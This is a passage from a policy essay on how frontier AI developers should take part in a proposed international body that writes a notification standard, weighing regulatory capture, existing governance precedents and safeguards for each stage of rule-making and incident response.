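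FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to approve most of its rules. The companies wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Their authority would therefore begin without federal oversight, the feature of FINRA that does most to prevent capture.

The AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up is not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models in its first round of assessments, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Some people in the industry fear that the organisation will become a barrier to entry. METR's founder is on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the organisers had not approached everyone on it. If she joined, an intergovernmental body would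 have to ask whether METR could still assess the companies involved independently.

**Private consensus standards.** *Taking Standards Seriously* (Alexander Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the best academic case for letting industry help write the rules. Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary standards from open committees of companies, academics and civil society have governed the internet and mobile networks well, and that such committees use engineers' knowledge, adapt quickly and work across borders. They admit that industry can capture these committees, but argue that they should be compared with real governments, which are slow and short of expertise, rather than with an ideal regulator.

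The comparison is fair, but its examples come with a commercial incentive to comply that safety rules lack. A phone maker that ignores the network standard loses sales because its phones can't make calls, whereas a developer that ignores a notification standard loses nothing unless a government penalises it. Private committees therefore seem well suited to writing test methods and report formats, but badly suited to deciding who must report.

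**Independent experts with an industry council.** *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would keep anyone with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, though former employees could join. Separate councils for industry and civil society would meet at least three times a year and comment on the committee's draft report. Working groups of 15 to 20 experts could each include up to three people with industry ties.

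The plan gives experts regular contact with companies while leaving the report to the independent members. But a council could add a footnote to the report only if its members agreed unanimously. This would leave out the disagreements experts most need to hear, so each company should be able to sign its own footnote.

The Center on International Cooperation supports this point by arguing that there is no unified "private sector". A single industry seat would go to whichever companies won the argument over it. Morse and colleagues avoid part of the problem by including smaller firms and companies that only use AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* would go further and add the leading developers to the core group on advanced AI, or make them observers if only countries could be members. Two of its authors worked at Google DeepMind.

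Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, criticise Altman for leaving out the UN. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, with companies "part of the conversation, but not owners of it". They would start with a coalition that includes "responsible companies" rather than wait for every state. Companies that helped found the agency could influence the rules on their own participation, so states should settle those rules before inviting them.

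Executives from companies including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic already sit beside heads of state on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunication agency helped to launch in July. Tanner and colleagues report that its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Giving executives the same rank as heads of state matters less there than it would in a body that wrote rules for their companies.

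China's main proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation between countries. A Chinese research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool benchmarks and other resources for evaluating AI models, which could help small states check the claims of developers from any country. But if China and the United States each led a separate standards body, a developer's home government could choose the one that required less of the developer.

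### The notification standard, stage by stage

Suppose the 50 states now draft the invented standard, with its duties to give notice before training and submit test results before release. The table shows one way to divide the work. Most of its parts have a precedent, but no body has tried them all together, so the combination rests on judgement.

| Stage | What developers may do | Safeguard | Cost | Precedent |
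|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Receive agendas, suggest topics in writing | Published suggestions; written reasons for dropping a topic | Firms get early warning and can lobby at home | Written submissions before the UN's 2026 Dialogue |
| Evidence | Submit data, answer questions, correct errors | Independent authors; published submissions, apart from sensitive facts | Slower work without insiders | Codex's expert committees; expert witnesses at the European Medicines Agency |
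| Drafting | Propose wording, speak when asked | Limits on company staff in delegations; funded public-interest observers; written reasons | Money, time and some expertise | New Zealand's rules for its Codex delegates; EU funding for consumer groups |
| Decision | Read the public record | Only officials vote; recorded votes | Firms may feel less committed | The FATF plenary |
| Review | Appeal on facts, submit new evidence | Recusal; fixed review dates | Repeated negotiations | ICANN's independent panels; the Montreal Protocol's reviews |

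Developers should learn at the agenda stage that states want a notification standard, because developers may spot a practical problem before anyone has worked on a draft. If a developer suggests a voluntary template instead, the secretariat should publish the suggestion under the company's name, and states that prefer the template should explain why in writing. Those explanations would leave evidence of the type of capture that is hardest to detect, in which a standard never gets written.

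Outsiders' suggestions are worth having. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Dialogue in July. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Keeping the agenda secret would mainly disadvantage charities and smaller firms, because 50 governments are unlikely to hide it from companies they talk to regularly. This is a judgement that none of the three older bodies offers a way to test, and critics could object that early notice gives the richest companies longest to lobby.

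**Evidence.** In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note that a British-led international assessment relied on published sources and had no way to use proprietary or classified data. They also warn that conflicts of interest could affect what companies choose to share. A body setting a capability threshold would face both problems.

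Each developer could therefore file a public document containing its arguments and requests, and a confidential one containing sensitive results for evaluators who had access to the company's records under national law. The body would choose the tests, and developers would register them in advance. Independent experts would write the assessment and then ask each developer separately to point out factual errors.

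A panel of experts may not know what to ask without a company insider among them. The panel could hear company scientists as witnesses, as the European Medicines Agency can. Codex's experience supports separating assessment from decisions, and ICANN's supports checking company data against other sources. Nobody yet knows how much a panel loses by excluding company employees entirely.

**Drafting.** The drafters should replace "will exceed" with the developer's own forecast, made by a method the body has approved. If a delegation later tried to delete the requirement for an approved method, the public log would show who proposed the deletion and their stated reasons.

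A duty to give written reasons could overwhelm the secretariat, because companies can send more arguments than officials can answer. The body could limit the work by capping the length of submissions, as the UN's Economic and Social Council does, and by answering each argument only once, however many companies make it. It should not let companies sue over a missing answer.

Each delegation could be limited to one company adviser, who would be listed with their employer and speak only when the head of delegation asked. Governments would object that they have the right to choose their own delegates, and a small state might lose its only expert. A company could avoid the limit by giving its wording to a friendly ministry. The limit would stop company employees from filling a delegation or casting its vote, which Codex's rules allow, but it would not remove companies' influence over governments.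 Its main benefit would be making some of that influence visible.

Public-interest groups also need seats. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials make the important decisions in private, although a poll found that 57 percent of Americans want immediate federal regulation. Hiring six specialists at 150,000 dollars each would cost 900,000 dollars a year, or 18,000 dollars per state if split among the 50 states. The European Union already pays consumer, environmental and labour groups to take part in European standards committees.

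However, a body that chooses and pays its own critics may choose mild ones. Multi-year grants awarded by a panel with no delegates would reduce that risk. Public-interest groups often can't afford to attend the older bodies' meetings, but experience there doesn't show that paying for six specialists would change the text.

When the body makes decisions, developers would have no vote and no right to block, and the chair would not count their views when looking for consensus. Companies have a stronger case for votes at ICANN, because their contracts there bind them to future policies. Frontier developers would be bound by national laws instead, and they can lobby the legislators. Developers could still settle details such as the format of a test report.

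Rules about company seats can't solve a harder problem, which is how the states vote. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 states could adopt the standard against the wishes of the United States and China, and it might then bind hardly anyone who trains a frontier model. If the body required both countries' consent, a developer could block the standard by persuading one of them. Choosing between these risks is a political judgement that may depend on how many developers sell in the countries that adopt the standard.

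**Review.** At the rate the UN panel gave in July, the length of task that AI agents can handle would grow three-fold to eight-fold in a year. The body should therefore reconsider the numerical threshold every year, but reopen the duties only every third year. Annual reviews would favour companies that can afford permanent representatives, but the body could offset this by keeping the old threshold in force until states adopted a new one. Because a fixed threshold covers more models over time, delay would make the standard stricter, and developers that wanted a higher threshold would have reason to supply good evidence quickly. The drawback is that the standard might reach smaller firms that pose little danger.

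A developer could appeal if it thought the body had misread its results, but its duties would continue during the appeal. Nobody with a financial interest in the developer or one of its rivals should hear the case. The field has so few specialists that this rule might exclude nearly everyone who understands the tests. The body could appoint a few academics and pay them well enough to give up consulting for companies.

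### Checks and emergencies

A developer's role in the body should depend on the task. When the body checks whether a developer has complied with the notification standard, the developer should only supply records and correct mistakes. It should not help choose the inspectors or see their questions in advance.

Developers should be much more closely involved during an incident. A duty officer at each developer should be able to join the response at once, see technical details from other companies and act on them without waiting for states to agree. Banks and other financial firms have exchanged warnings of cyberattacks through an industry centre since 1999. The officers would have to share only information about the incident, because discussing release plans with rivals, even in an emergency, would raise the same antitrust problem as agreeing with them to slow down. States should also keep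 the response team out of drafting rules, because they would find it hard to refuse a change requested by a company that had just helped to stop an attack.
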